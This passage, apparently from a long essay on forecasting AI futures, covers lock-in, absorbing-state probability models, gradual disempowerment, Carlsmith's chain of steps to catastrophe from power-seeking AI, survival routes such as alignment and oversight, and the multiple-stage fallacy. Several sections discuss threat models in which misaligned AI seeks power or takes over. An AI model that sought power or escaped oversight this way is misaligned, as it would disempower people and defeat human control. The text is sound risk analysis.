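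Lock-in would make an outcome permanent. Forethought uses a definition from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in which a feature of the world becomes locked in at some time if its long-run form was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. Other features can keep changing. In the past, regimes ended because rulers died, successors disagreed with them, citizens rebelled, rivals invaded or new technology changed the balance of power. MacAskill describes how AI could remove these causes. A dominant power could write a constitution, train an AI to enforce it, and give that AI control of the police and army. It could store copies of the AI in many places and periodically reload the original to check that later versions had not drifted.

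This plan works only if people can align AI reliably, so a forecaster who thinks alignment is nearly impossible can't also expect human dictators to rule forever by this method. Some of the technologies MacAskill lists could also make lock-in less likely. He worries that people who can edit their own minds will make their beliefs unshakeable, but they might instead change their beliefs more often. He isn't certain that lock-in will happen, and he thinks even a dictator might choose to give up power. He estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, so about two-thirds would remain.

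### A model with absorbing states

A simple probability model shows what these mechanisms would establish if they worked. Suppose the world is in a contested middle state, in which nobody has won. Using invented numbers, suppose also that each year it has a 2% chance of passing to catastrophe and a 3% chance of passing to a secure good state. Both are absorbing states, which means the world never leaves them.

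Let p be the probability that a world now in the middle eventually ends in catastrophe. Either catastrophe comes this year, or the world is still in the middle next year and faces the same p again:

p = 0.02 + 0.95 × p

Solving this gives p = 0.02 / 0.05, or 40%. The good state has the other 60%, and no other outcome has any probability in the long run. A forecaster can know this without knowing when or how the world will leave the middle.

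In the same model, the chance of still being in the middle after ten years is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. So a writer who says that only two outcomes are possible in the end and a sceptic who expects things to be still unsettled in ten years can both be right.

Two changes to the assumptions give very different results. One adds a third absorbing state, perhaps a permanent balance among countries that can all defend themselves, and gives the world a 5% chance of entering it each year. The other keeps the original two absorbing states but halves both exit rates every year.

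| Assumptions | Catastrophe | Good state | Added state | Middle forever | In the middle after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% and 3% a year | 40% | 60% | – | 0% | 60% |
| Added state at 5% a year | 20% | 30% | 50% | 0% | 35% |
| Original rates, halving yearly | 4% | 6% | – | 90% | 90% |

Adding this state leaves the yearly risk of catastrophe at 2% but halves the eventual probability of catastrophe. Anyone who omitted the state would therefore get a long-run estimate twice as high as it should be, even with the correct yearly risk.

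Halving the exit rates each year matters even more. The middle then has about a 90% chance of lasting forever, although the world could still leave it in any year. The world is certain to leave eventually if the sum of the yearly exit chances grows without limit, but it may never leave if that sum is finite. If the exit chance is 5% in the first year, half of 5% in the second, a third of 5% in the third, and so on, the world is certain to leave eventually, but there is about a 69% chance that it is still in the middle after a thousand years.

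The end states must also be absorbing, meaning that a world that enters one never leaves it. If the "secure" good state has a 0.1% chance each year of falling into catastrophe, the probability of catastrophe approaches 100% over time, though half the good worlds would still be intact after almost 700 years.

If a treaty halves both original exit rates, the average wait before anything irreversible happens doubles from 20 years to 40, but the eventual split is still 40/60. To improve the odds as well, people need to use the extra time for something that changes the ratio between the rates, such as safety research. If the rate of catastrophe falls by half and the other rate stays the same, the eventual probability of catastrophe drops from 40% to 25%.

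### How long the middle can last

Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* divides the long-term possibilities into extinction, endlessly repeated collapse and recovery, a permanent plateau, and a "posthuman" condition in which technology has fundamentally changed human life. He argues that the cycle of collapse and recovery and the plateau are both unlikely to last. For the cycle to repeat forever, something would have to bring down every advanced civilization without ever killing everyone. A permanent plateau would need an obstacle that people could never overcome, even by taking one feasible step at a time.

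These are good reasons because a critic can see what would defeat them. Bostrom himself describes one possible obstacle, a technology so complex that nobody could build it by trial and error or test its parts separately. But he is reasoning about very long periods. He discusses extinction over 100,000 years, and asks people who doubt a new technology whether they think it still won't exist in 10,000 years. If the world has a 0.1% chance each year of leaving the middle, it will almost certainly do so within 10,000 years, but the chance over the next thirty is only about 3%. Some early nuclear forecasters similarly went from claiming that a standoff couldn't last forever to claiming that it couldn't last long.

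Writers on AI usually shorten the timescale by assuming an intelligence explosion, in which progress accelerates rapidly as AI improves AI. MacAskill expects that this would bring many new technologies within years or decades. The argument that the range of outcomes is narrow therefore depends partly on how fast AI progresses.

He also argues that power can become permanent in stages, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". A world government that is secure for ten years could use that time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. But longer terms aren't enough by themselves. If each term has a 5% chance of failure, the government has about a 60% chance of surviving ten terms, which add up to more than 10,000 years, but it still falls eventually. To last forever, it must also keep lowering its chance of failure each term, fast enough that the chances for all the terms add up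 to a finite number.

The same arithmetic applies to a balance of power, which could reach escape velocity if several countries each become a little more secure every decade. MacAskill discusses this as defence-dominance, where holding territory is much easier than conquering it. Castles and trenches gave defenders only a temporary advantage, because attackers found ways around them. But once people have discovered nearly everything there is to discover, an advantage for defenders might last. He thinks this is especially plausible if different groups settle different star systems. Countries could also sign treaties enforced by AIs they had inspected together. Lock-in could therefore leave many independent powers in place rather than a single winner.

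### Defences that improve alongside attack

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, questions how easily one AI could win. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he largely accepts the scenario's pace of progress but objects that only one side benefits from it. The leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences barely improve, even though the scenario includes a cure for cancer by 2029. Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second strongest can put air filters and virus sensors in buildings.

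Buterin gives rough numbers for defences against the biological attack that ends the story. Cleaner air might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut transmission by a factor of 18, which he thinks would stop every airborne disease that exists today, including measles. That figure assumes that none of the measures makes another less useful. He also admits that they would not stop mosquito-sized drones or "mirror life", organisms made of mirror-image molecules. But his argument doesn't require a perfect defence, because an AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose, and a good chance that its attack would partly fail might be enough to deter it.

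The defences fail if the attacker already controls local security forces, can hack everyone's systems at once, or dominates the flow of information so thoroughly that nobody tries to defend themselves. Buterin is optimistic about defending against hacking, because software developers could use equally capable AI to find flaws before releasing their code. To counter persuasion, he wants people, or at least officials, to have AI advisers loyal to them.

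*AI 2027* implies that the defenders would be relying on the attacker for protection, because by the time of the attack one misaligned AI has replaced the leading American and Chinese systems. If alignment is hard enough, the second-strongest AI might also be misaligned, and a balance of power between the two would protect them from each other but not protect people.

So the race ending is still plausible despite Buterin's objection, but only in a very centralized world. Buterin regards this as a choice, calling the leading AI's ability to eliminate everyone else a "knob" that people can adjust. He says defence is unrealistic when one actor gets far ahead, so he is wary of plans to build a single aligned AI that dominates the world, since nobody could resist it if its alignment failed. If he is right, some attempts to reach the good ending would make the bad one more likely.

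### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower route to a similar end, in which no AI attacks anyone and better defences would not help. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well largely because they need people. In the United States, about 60% of national output has gone to workers for over a century. States need taxpayers, soldiers, and officials who could refuse an order. If AI does the work of all these people, voting and consumer choice remain, but those in power face less pressure to respect them. Similarly, governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them.

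Kulveit and colleagues also explain why one part of society might fail to correct another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. Nobody starves, but people now depend on a state that doesn't need them. The companies can also use their wealth to influence the government and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be an effectively irreversible loss of human influence, and possibly extinction.

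*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) makes a stronger claim that the outcome is irreversible. It argues that AI-run media draw attention to emotional crises, governments lose the ability to plan ahead, and AI systems preserve the values of the period in which people built them. The paper grants that an institution could rebuild its skill at preventing disasters, but says that rational institutions will not pay to do so. It gives too little support for concluding that they will never pay because rebuilding is expensive. Governments sometimes spend heavily on prevention after a disaster, as when they tighten building codes after an earthquake.

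Jedlička (2026) argues against these accounts on sociological grounds in *Why do we need social singularity?*. He objects that gradual scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse and leave out how people would react to their own decline. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811–12, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. The workers AI displaces are often skilled professionals, who may be better able to organize. American screenwriters have already gone on strike for protection against AI. Jedlička also expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a uniform worldwide decline less likely.

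Jedlička mainly proposes that society may change abruptly before the technology does. He calls the point at which the expectation of superhuman AI alone provokes a reaction strong enough to redirect its development the "social singularity". A bank can fail because its customers believe it will, but a forecast that people will lose control of AI could have the opposite effect, by frightening them into preventing it.

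Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, so the charge that they ignore it is not entirely fair. They ask why people wouldn't notice and coordinate, and answer that economic pressure would spread into politics and culture. They add that a state with advanced AI could foresee unrest and shut it down, but this applies to a late stage, when machines already do the work of the police. Resistance might begin much earlier, while governments and companies still need people to cooperate, and Jedlička's criticism is strongest for that period.

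His examples don't show that resistance would succeed. He acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order. He also accepts that society might follow the gradual path for a long time before anything interrupts it, and that an AI could attempt a takeover whatever the public thinks. Differences between countries don't guarantee safety either. A region that restricts AI escapes only if faster-moving regions can't outcompete or coerce it, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that they could.

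In terms of the model, social conflict could lower the yearly chance of disempowerment, add a new end state such as a lasting ban, or raise the chance of a catastrophic war. Jedlička doesn't estimate which effect would be largest. He gives good reasons to doubt that the exit rates will stay constant for decades, but these are not reasons to expect a good ending.

### When "the same outcome" is several outcomes

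The word "disempowerment" covers very different outcomes. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may be richer than today but have little say in what happens, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to obtain basic necessities. Relative disempowerment follows naturally if AI replaces human labour. Absolute disempowerment also requires AI systems to outbid people for land and energy, and governments to let this happen.

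*The Future of Humanity* uses an even broader category, existential disaster, which Bostrom defines as either the annihilation of intelligent life that originated on Earth or a permanent and drastic reduction in its potential. This category makes sense for someone asking whether humanity will achieve all it could, but anyone who wants to know whether their grandchildren will be alive needs separate figures for extinction and lost potential.

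Even human extinction and an empty universe are different outcomes. Forethought points out that an AI that wiped out humanity would probably go on to build its own civilization. The difference would hardly matter to the people it killed, but whether the outcome is as bad as an empty universe depends on what that civilization would be like.

Longer lists of futures make the merged categories easier to see. In *Possible Futures* (2026), the programmer Fernando Borretti maps six questions about AI onto ten endings. In one of them, a misaligned superintelligence mostly ignores humans and leaves for another star. *60+ Possible Futures* includes a similar case, as well as a "zoo-keeper" AI that keeps some people alive and largely undisturbed. Neither list shows how likely such an ending is. *60+ Possible Futures* is a brainstorm, open to any new scenario that its compiler thinks has at least a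 0.01% chance.

A long list of outcomes can also mix temporary states with permanent ones. Borretti includes an international agreement to stop superintelligence, but notes that it might fail and send the world back to the start. Unless someone shows why the agreement would last, it should count as an intermediate state. He also suggests that a ruling AI's values could drift over millions of years. Readers therefore can't determine the number of permanent states by counting the entries.

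Treating different bad outcomes as one does the most harm when a remedy for one makes another more likely. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) gives the example of restricting advanced AI to governments and trusted organizations. This may keep dangerous systems away from reckless users, but it also concentrates power, which wider access and more transparency would help prevent.

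Suppose the 2% yearly chance of catastrophe in the model consists of a 1% chance of extinction and a 1% chance of permanent dictatorship. Each then has an eventual probability of 20%. Now suppose tight control halves the yearly chance of extinction and doubles that of dictatorship, while the chance of reaching the good state stays at 3%. The eventual probability of extinction falls to 9%, and that of dictatorship rises to 36%. Someone who thinks extinction is far worse than dictatorship might accept this change, but a forecast that reports only "catastrophe" would show a rise from 40% to 45%, making the policy look like a failure.

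## Multiplying conditional probabilities along a chain of steps

The yearly risks in that model are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones because AI has never caused a catastrophe of this kind. Many writers instead use a conditional chain. They break an outcome into steps and multiply the probabilities of each step given the ones before. The result is right if every probability is right, but describing an outcome as a long chain tends to make it look unlikely, whether the outcome is catastrophe or survival.

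### Six steps to catastrophe

Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, released a chain of this kind in April 2021. His report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), concerns AI systems with three traits. They outperform the best humans at some task that brings power, such as science, hacking or persuasion, they make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could gain from having power over people. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for "advanced", "planning" and "strategic". Every step in his chain has to happen by 2070.

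| Step | Probability given the earlier steps | All steps so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
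| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The first number is Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress, which draws on research at Open Philanthropy and on expert opinion. He chose 80% for incentives because planning and an understanding of power would help with many tasks, though collections of specialized systems might do the same work. He gave the third step only 40% because testing could expose many dangerous systems, and training could remove much of the tendency to seek power. At the fourth step he expects careless developers to take risks and put pressure on the others, but also early accidents that people might learn from. The fifth number is low because a trillion dollars of damage, only about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from the end of human control.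 He says he hasn't thought much about the last number.

Carlsmith asked readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". When he entered low and high values for the steps, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. Raising each 65% to 75%, the 80% to 92% and each 40% to 46% is enough to double the total to about 10%. In May 2022 he added a note that put the total above 10%, but he gave no new numbers for the steps, so readers can't tell which of them had changed.

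### Ten steps to a transformed economy

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) used a longer chain to reach a much smaller probability. Ari Allyn-Feuer, who worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, who worked at OpenAI, wrote the essay for an Open Philanthropy contest. They asked whether AI will do nearly all valuable work by 2043 for no more than it costs to have humans do it, which they took to mean under $25 an hour. This is stricter than the usual meaning of transformative AI. An AI with human-level intelligence that advised governments and wrote best-selling books would not count if it cost too much to run.

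| Step by 2043 | Probability given the earlier steps | Main consideration |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% | Nobody knows how, but progress is promising |
| AGI learns faster than humans | 40% | Many skills take people years of practice |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | Computers are much less efficient than brains |
| Robots become cheap and good | 60% | They still fail at basic tasks |
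| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | The investment could be enormous |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | People will fear for their jobs and security |
| AI doesn't cause a delay | 90% | Advanced AI may itself advise caution |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | An invasion of Taiwan would stop most AI chip production |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | Engineered diseases become easier to make |
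| Depressions don't derail progress | 95% | Severe ones are rare |

The product is 0.4%. The contest's judges had put the chance of AGI by 2043 at roughly 10% to 45%, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders write that an estimate above 10% seems to require probabilities that "feel unreasonably high". They still expect stunning progress in AI over the same period, and they think transformative AGI is rather likely by 2100.

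The third step lowers the overall probability more than any other. They estimate that the human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, and that AGI has an 80% chance of needing somewhere between a ten-thousandth of that and ten thousand times as much. They also estimate that computer hardware in 2023 was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain, and they expected it to improve at most about a hundredfold in 15 years. Hardware would then still be roughly 1,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain, and AGI could make up the difference only by needing much less computation than a brain does.

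Part of this reasoning was out of date by late 2026. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., October 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. The model got 49 right at an average cost of under $3 each, and a typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. Even if the expert needed only an hour, the model's cost would be far below $25 an hour. So AI already does some highly skilled mental work cheaply, without a hundredfold improvement in hardware. The step itself is still open, because the $25 an hour has to cover nearly every kind of work, including any robots a job needs.

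The first step also looks more likely than it did. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that public models succeed about half the time on tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested. These tasks are a small part of what people do for a living, but the results are far better than those of the struggling robots and simulated worms that the 2023 essay used to illustrate how much was missing.

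It is harder to say whether AI learns faster than humans. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched its reasoning test *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026, people could solve all of it and the leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). But these scores measure progress from one model to the next, and the step is about how quickly an AI can learn a skill that takes a person years.

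None of these results concerns robots. The last five steps can't succeed before 2043, though any of them could fail sooner. The signs on regulation are mixed so far. The European Union has postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to outlaw superintelligence, but it has not become law (*Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, Reason, November 2026).

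If the first three steps were now certain, the probabilities of the other seven would still multiply to about 10%. Anyone who keeps those probabilities therefore has to believe that cheap, fast-learning AGI would probably fail to transform the economy by 2043.

A reader could also mistake 0.4% for the chance that AI becomes dangerous by 2043. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that an AI wouldn't have to be cheap or versatile to design a weapon that kills everyone, since it would only have to do so once. Their chain therefore doesn't rule out Sable, the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's story.

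### Four ways to survive

Three philosophers approached the question from the other end. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, list four ways in which humanity could survive the next few thousand years of AI:

1. Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop anyone from building extremely powerful AI.
2. Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research.
3. Alignment: powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
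4. Oversight: people reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

Any one of these routes is enough for humanity to survive, so AI destroys humanity only if all four fail. "Destroys" here includes extinction, near-extinction and a world in which people can no longer make meaningful choices, but not one in which AI merely holds political power. Cappelen and colleagues then calculate how likely several imaginary people should think this destruction is. Each percentage is the chance that a route works if the ones before it have failed.

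| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

They conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". To keep it to 5% or less, someone who gives the two plateaus a combined chance of 80% must give alignment and oversight together at least 75%, which they describe as a strong attitude. But a person reaches 75% by giving alignment a 50% chance and oversight a 50% chance if alignment fails. Giving all four routes 50% in this way leaves a risk of 6.25%, close to the 5% threshold. A fifth route at 50% would lower the risk to about 3%, while having only three routes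 would raise it to 12.5%.

For a "hesitant pessimist" who gives each of the four routes to survival a 5% to 25% chance, Cappelen and colleagues report a risk of destruction of roughly 24% to 81%. The lower figure should be 32%, which is 0.75⁴. A fifth route with a 25% chance would reduce it to 24%, which shows how much one route matters. They also write that the strong optimist thinks survival is 6,561 times as likely as the pessimist does, but that is the ratio between their estimates of the risk of destruction. Their estimates of the chance of survival are 99.99% and 34%, which differ by a factor of about three.

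It therefore matters whether the list of routes is complete. In a preprint of the paper, Cappelen and colleagues discuss several stranger possibilities, including repeated good luck, people merging with AI, and misaligned AIs that keep each other in check. They treat most of these as special cases of alignment or oversight. They say readers could add an entry for other survival stories, but see no obvious reason why it would vindicate the strong optimist. They are probably right, since getting from 6.25% to 0.01% would take nine or ten more routes at even odds. But a single extra route could bring a moderate optimist below the 5% threshold.

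### Turning the chain around

Carlsmith's chain and the survival stories both make destruction depend on a series of things going wrong. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares of MIRI shows that survival can also be made to depend on a series of conditions. He suggests that humanity might need three things to survive to 2070: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and researchers who take alignment seriously and are competent at it. Someone trying to be suitably uncertain might give these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to only a 22.5% chance of survival.

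These aren't Soares's own numbers, and each looks moderate. But anyone who accepted both this chain and Carlsmith's would put the probability of catastrophe at about 5% and the probability of survival at 22.5%. If we set aside disasters unrelated to AI, the two should add up to 100%, but they add up to less than 28%. At least one of the chains must leave out many of the ways its outcome could happen.

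In his reply to Soares, Carlsmith points out some gaps in the survival chain. People might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, and a not very competent research community might still solve an easy version of the problem. He thinks his own chain has fewer gaps, because almost any story of AI catastrophe involves strong incentives and difficult alignment. Soares's three requirements do seem easier to do without. But Soares's example still shows that moderate-looking probabilities at each step can produce an extreme total, in either direction.

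### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to 1.6%, and put the total at about 2%. While the race was still going on, Yudkowsky used this forecast as his main example of the multiple-stage fallacy, his term for reaching a falsely low probability by listing many stages and multiplying their probabilities.

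Trump went on to win, but that alone proves little, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. The odds partway through are better evidence. After Trump had passed four of the six stages, Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while the odds on prediction markets, where people bet on events, were 74%. By then people had learned something about Trump that made the remaining stages look much easier, and Silver had not allowed for this in his original 50% figures.

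Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* reports that Silver later wrote, "we basically got the Republican race wrong". The Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose* argues that Silver's website committed itself to a wrong path with the six stages. It also argues that Trump became recognizable as a serious contender sometime between July 2015 and January 2016, before any state had voted. A forecaster who treated the stages as linked could have used that early evidence to raise all the later probabilities together.

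Yudkowsky describes three errors that can contribute to the fallacy. People condition too weakly on the earlier stages, ignore other routes to the outcome, and choose probabilities too close to the middle. He doesn't think ignoring other routes played a critical part in Silver's forecast. Fixing one of these errors doesn't fix the others.

### Weak conditioning

Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance each to a "fast" world and a "slow" world, and some outcome requires five steps. Each step has a 90% chance in the fast world and a 30% chance in the slow world. On its own, each step has a 60% chance, the average of the two. Multiplying the five together gives 0.6⁵, or about 8%.

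The right answer comes from working out each world separately and then averaging the results:

(0.9⁵ + 0.3⁵) / 2 = (0.590 + 0.002) / 2 ≈ 30%

The forecaster mistakenly assigned 60% to all five steps, when only the first has that probability. The first step is three times as likely in a fast world as in a slow one, so if it happens, the chance that the world is fast rises from 50% to 75%, which makes the second step more likely too.

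| Step | Chance that the world is fast, before this step | Chance of this step | Chance of all steps so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 75% | 75% | 45% |
| 3 | 90% | 84% | 38% |
| 4 | 96% | 88% | 33% |
| 5 | 99% | 89% | 30% |

Multiplying the numbers in the third column gives the right answer, but estimating them is psychologically difficult. For the fifth step, a forecaster has to imagine being surprised four times in a row and then ask what they would believe. Yudkowsky suspects that even people who know they should do this don't change their minds nearly as much as they would if the surprises really happened.

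Carlsmith may have done this at his fifth step, where he gives a 40% chance that AI systems which have done a trillion dollars of damage go on to disempower humanity. Soares thinks few systems could do that much damage without also being able to disempower humanity. In his reply, Carlsmith was sympathetic and said he had been thinking of revising the number to reflect a closer link between the two.

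Two steps in the 2043 chain are linked in a similar way. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that manufacturing will be easy if AGI needs about 100,000 silicon wafers' worth of chips and nearly impossible if it needs a billion. Low computing needs would also make AGI cheap to run. So if running costs have fallen below $25 an hour, AGI probably needs relatively little computing power, which also makes it easier to supply enough chips. Their 46% estimate for chip production already allows for a world on track to AGI, and they say it would otherwise be well below that, but it's unclear whether they raised it enough.

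Conditioning on earlier steps can also lower the probability of a later one. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect AGI to make both war and regulation more likely, because a country that is falling behind may lash out and people who fear for their jobs may demand laws. If they are right, a forecaster who ignored this connection would overestimate the probability of the whole chain.

For the survival stories, taking earlier failures into account usually raises the estimated risk. Suppose each of the four routes fails 90% of the time in a badly governed world and 30% of the time in a well-governed one, and the two worlds are equally likely. Multiplying the average failure rate of 60% across the four routes gives a 13% chance that all of them fail, but the true figure is 33%. Cappelen and colleagues tell readers to judge each route as if the earlier ones had failed, and their preprint acknowledges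 that some of the problems facing alignment also face oversight. Their moderate optimist nevertheless gives oversight a 50% chance after three failures, the same as technical plateau gets at the start. Someone who had watched a ban and alignment both fail might reasonably be more worried about oversight.

### Other routes and middling numbers

A chain leaves out every other way of reaching the same outcome. Carlsmith says his 5% is a lower bound, since someone might, for example, deploy a dangerous system by accident or build one out of scientific curiosity. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases, though he calls the adjustment "especially unprincipled".

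The correction could be large in principle. A second set of routes with its own 5% chance and no overlap with the first would double the total. But someone has to describe those routes and argue that they are likely. Soares mentions accidental use and a general category of strange violations of Carlsmith's conditions, which is hard to quantify. Carlsmith doubts that the missing routes account for close to half the risk.

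Another problem is that people who have read about overconfidence hesitate to say 95% and drift towards 50% when they are unsure. Soares points out that n steps at 50% give a total of 1 in 2ⁿ, so an author can halve the total by adding another such step. Even ten steps at 90% each give a total of only about 35%. The ten steps in the 2043 essay have a typical value of about 58%. They would need to average about 93% to give even odds of transformative AGI, and an author who listed ten numbers that high would seem reckless even if they were correct.

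A 74% chance that Trump would pass both of the final two stages of his nomination requires something like 90% for one and 80% for the other. Yudkowsky notes that these numbers would sound overconfident without a prediction market behind them, and that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages.

Carlsmith's appendix has a shorter chain of three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which gives about 5%, like the long one. Soares assigned the same three steps 85%, 95% and 95%, which gives 77%. He then guessed that using six steps would give him a lower total, and tried it. His estimates of 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100% gave 69%, eight points lower, even though he knew which error he was looking for.

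### In defence of splitting a claim

Yudkowsky's other example is Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them) works. Kaufman broke the question down into a long series of possible failures and ended up sceptical. Yudkowsky called the result "absolutely ridiculous and egregious".

Replying under Yudkowsky's post, Kaufman said that all his probabilities assumed the earlier failures had not happened, though he hadn't made this clear enough. He had left out alternative routes on purpose because he thought one path was far more likely than any other. He also denied looking for reasons to be sceptical. Friends had mostly convinced him that cryonics might work, and he changed his mind only when he tried to estimate the probability. He wanted more examples of people using the method, and evidence of whether it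 had helped, before calling it a fallacy.

This last request is reasonable. Yudkowsky offers two examples, and nobody yet knows how the second turns out. The first, a failed political forecast, isn't enough to show that multiplying probabilities along a chain usually gives an answer that is too low.

Kaufman's first defence is weaker, because an author can state conditional probabilities and still not adjust them enough for the success of earlier steps. A commenter on the post illustrated this with Kaufman's figures, which imply only about a 3% chance that someone is frozen properly and stays frozen. If that did happen, one likely explanation would be that cryonics had become large and successful. More people would then be working on revival, so most of the later failures would be less likely. Adjusting about 30 probabilities in this way is daunting, and the commenter doubted that Kaufman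 had managed it.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answer the same two charges in advance. They admit that a framework that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but they say they chose generic steps that don't assume any particular kind of AI, and they list how their conditional numbers differ from their unconditional ones. Their essay is therefore better than Silver's list. But it leaves the third error mostly unanswered, because they support their conclusion by citing how hard it is to find numbers that give more than 10%. A reader with the usual reluctance to write down 95% would have the same difficulty whether or not the conclusion was true.

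The best reply is that refusing to split a claim can also mislead. Carlsmith warns that compressing an argument into very few premises can hide how much it assumes. Some claims require many things to happen. His example, in the exchange with Soares, is the prediction that lightning will strike you next New Year's Day while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. Someone who judged this as a single event and settled on 10% would make a much worse mistake than someone who multiplied the probabilities of its parts.

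Splitting an estimate into steps also shows where people disagree. Soares's 77% is about 17 times Carlsmith's 5%. In the three-step version, they differ by a factor of only 1.3 on whether anyone can build such AI by 2070, 2.7 on the difficulty of alignment, and almost 5 on whether misaligned systems in use would disempower humanity. So although they argued at length about when AGI will arrive, settling that question would barely narrow the gap. On the last step, which matters most, Soares expects governments and companies to squander any warning, citing the response to COVID-19, while Carlsmith thinks a vivid disaster that killed 50 million people could lead to research bans and intense international cooperation. People can look for evidence about how governments and companies respond to warnings, which they couldn't do if each side had stated only a total.

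### Checking a chain

A quick way to test a chain of estimates is to stop partway and check whether the remaining probabilities are believable. In Carlsmith's original chain, once power-seeking AI has done a trillion dollars of damage, the chance of existential catastrophe is 0.4 × 0.95, or 38%. Anyone who imagines living through that damage and finds 38% far too low has not fully taken the earlier steps into account when estimating the later ones. Someone who thinks governments would respond by shutting the systems down may find it too high.

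It also helps to look for a factor that would affect several steps at once, such as how much computation AGI needs or how competent governments are. If there is one, the author should work out the whole chain separately for each of its values and then average the totals, as in the fast and slow worlds. In his reply to Soares, Carlsmith suggests making the factor a separate premise. For Trump's nomination, this would have meant first asking whether he was a very effective campaigner. A forecaster who gave that a 30% chance, and then gave such a campaigner a 60% chance of winning, would have reached 18% before considering other ways Trump might win.

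A reader can test for missing routes by removing one step and asking whether the outcome could still happen. Cheap robots are necessary by definition in the 2043 chain, because AI can't do nearly all human work without them, but they would not be necessary in a chain about whether AI could cause a catastrophe. If a plausible route remains without the step, the total should include that route's probability.

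Regrouping the steps is a good test of middling probabilities. If an author merges six steps into three, the total probability should stay about the same, but this tests the original estimates only if someone estimates the new steps afresh. Carlsmith's two versions give similar totals, 5.1% and 4.6%, but this is weak evidence because he says he tried to make his probabilities consistent. A better test would be to give the two versions to different people with similar views and compare their answers.

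Finally, the author should write an equally careful chain for the opposite outcome. If the probabilities of catastrophe and survival add up to well under 100%, at least one chain is missing routes or has numbers that are too low. The author can't assign the shortfall to survival just because nobody has proved catastrophe, or to catastrophe just because nobody has a plan to prevent it.

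## Laboratory experiments on omitted and imagined possibilities

An author can check a chain for missing routes, but most readers only see the finished list. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people respond when a list leaves out some possibilities, or when somebody describes one possibility in more detail than the others. They asked about cars, floods and families rather than AI, but their results matter for scenario arguments, which usually describe a few futures at length and leave the rest unnamed.

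### A car that will not start

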